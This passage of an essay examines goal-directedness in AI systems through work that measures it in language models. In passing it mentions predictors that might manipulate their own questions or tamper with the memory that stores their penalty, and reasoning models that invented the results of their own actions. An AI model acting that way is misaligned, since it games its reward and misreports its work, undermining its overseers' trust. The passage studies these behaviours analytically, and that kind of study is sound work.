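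The definition also separates the searcher from the calculator. If the penalty becomes the plain distance from the truth, a searcher that knows this changes its credences to 0 or 1, while the calculator does not. But a program could also adapt to this change without comparing any credences, if it contained the instruction "if the penalty is the plain distance, round every credence to 0 or 1". To tell such a program from a searcher, one would have to try changes that its programmer had not foreseen.

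### Measures of goal-directedness

More recent work tries to measure how strongly a system pursues a goal, instead of sorting systems into agents and non-agents. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, calculate how much better one can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a given goal, more or less competently, than by assuming that it acts at random. Suppose a mouse goes towards cheese 80% of the time. Its score is

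0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, which is the same as one bit. At 0.19 per move, the first mouse would need about 36 moves to provide ten bits of evidence. (A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, since its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.)

This measure does not distinguish the searcher from the calculator. If both must report their credence in whole hundredths, each has 101 options and always chooses the one with the lowest expected penalty, so both get the highest possible score, ln 101 ≈ 4.6. The measure compares the goal with random behaviour, which nobody thinks is how a good predictor works, rather than with a fixed rule that gives the same answers.

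MacDermott and colleagues list other limits of the score. It depends on which variables researchers choose, and any system that never acts randomly gets the top score if its own actions can count as its goal. They therefore think measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very informative. The score also describes a system only in the situations where researchers measured it.

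A system may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) try to separate these causes in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They divide a model's improvement over random choice by the improvement it would achieve if it fully used its abilities. In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, and it can measure each block as often as it likes, with some error each time. Suppose random towers average 15 centimetres, the model's skill at measuring would allow an average of 16, and its actual towers average 15.6. The model has gained 0.6 centimetres out of a possible 1, so its score is 0.6.

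Most of the eight models the researchers tested in spring 2025 did not make full use of their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. They often took too few measurements, and encouraging prompts helped only somewhat. Anyone who expected these models to find out whatever they needed because they wanted to be right would have predicted their behavior wrongly. Those models are now old, and the researchers left out reasoning models, which often invented the results of their own actions. Newer models may well do better. But the experiment shows that a model can be able to estimate something accurately and still not take the measurements it needs to do so.

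Other researchers also look inside the system. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) combines the intentional stance with a study of a network's internals, and notes that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small grids. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B find its way through grids to a goal square. When the model needed a key to open a door, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key.

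Trying to reach the goal square would not explain those moves, though a habit of collecting keys might. Arghal and colleagues also trained probes on the model's internal activity and recovered a rough map of the grid, including the positions of the model and the goal. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map, so a move that looks like a mistake on the real grid can be sensible on the model's own map. The researchers conclude that behaviour alone cannot establish what a system is pursuing. To test whether a predictor searches over credences, one could similarly look inside it for several candidate credences and an estimate of the penalty each would bring.

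Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. One objection is that goals can be more or less specific. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. In another example, a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, so an observer cannot tell whether the mouse was collecting black holes or walking at random.

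The problem of detail arises for accuracy. A predictor that gives good answers might have the goal of being right about this question, being right about all questions, or keeping a low number in the memory location that stores its penalty. It would give the same answers under any of these goals until it could influence later questions or tamper with the memory. But whether a program scores several credences before adopting one is a narrower question than whether it is an agent, and the answer does not depend on where we draw the program's boundary.

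### When the shorthand is harmless

Saying that a reasoner forms beliefs as if it maximised accuracy does no harm when its credences can't affect the facts or its later questions, it can't choose its questions or evidence, and the measure of accuracy is strictly proper. Conditionalising and maximising expected accuracy then lead to the same credence, so someone who wants to know only that credence can use whichever description is easier. A weather forecaster whom nobody can hear meets these conditions fairly well, but a forecaster whose predictions cause bank runs doesn't, because those predictions affect the facts.

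Describing a reasoner as an agent is worth the added complexity when it correctly predicts something that the fixed procedure does not, such as how the reasoner will respond to a new penalty for thinking time. This is more likely when describing how a reasoner selects inference steps or gathers information than how it sets its credences, because the value of a step or a measurement can change while the evidence stays the same. The description is also useful when the procedure is too complicated to write down, as with the Go network, though the network may not search.

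An engineer can describe a predictor as a fixed procedure and still sensibly prepare for the possibility that it is an agent. If the odds that it manipulates its questions are 1 to 1,024, a safeguard would be worth 1,000 dollars when the manipulation would otherwise do more than about a million dollars of damage.
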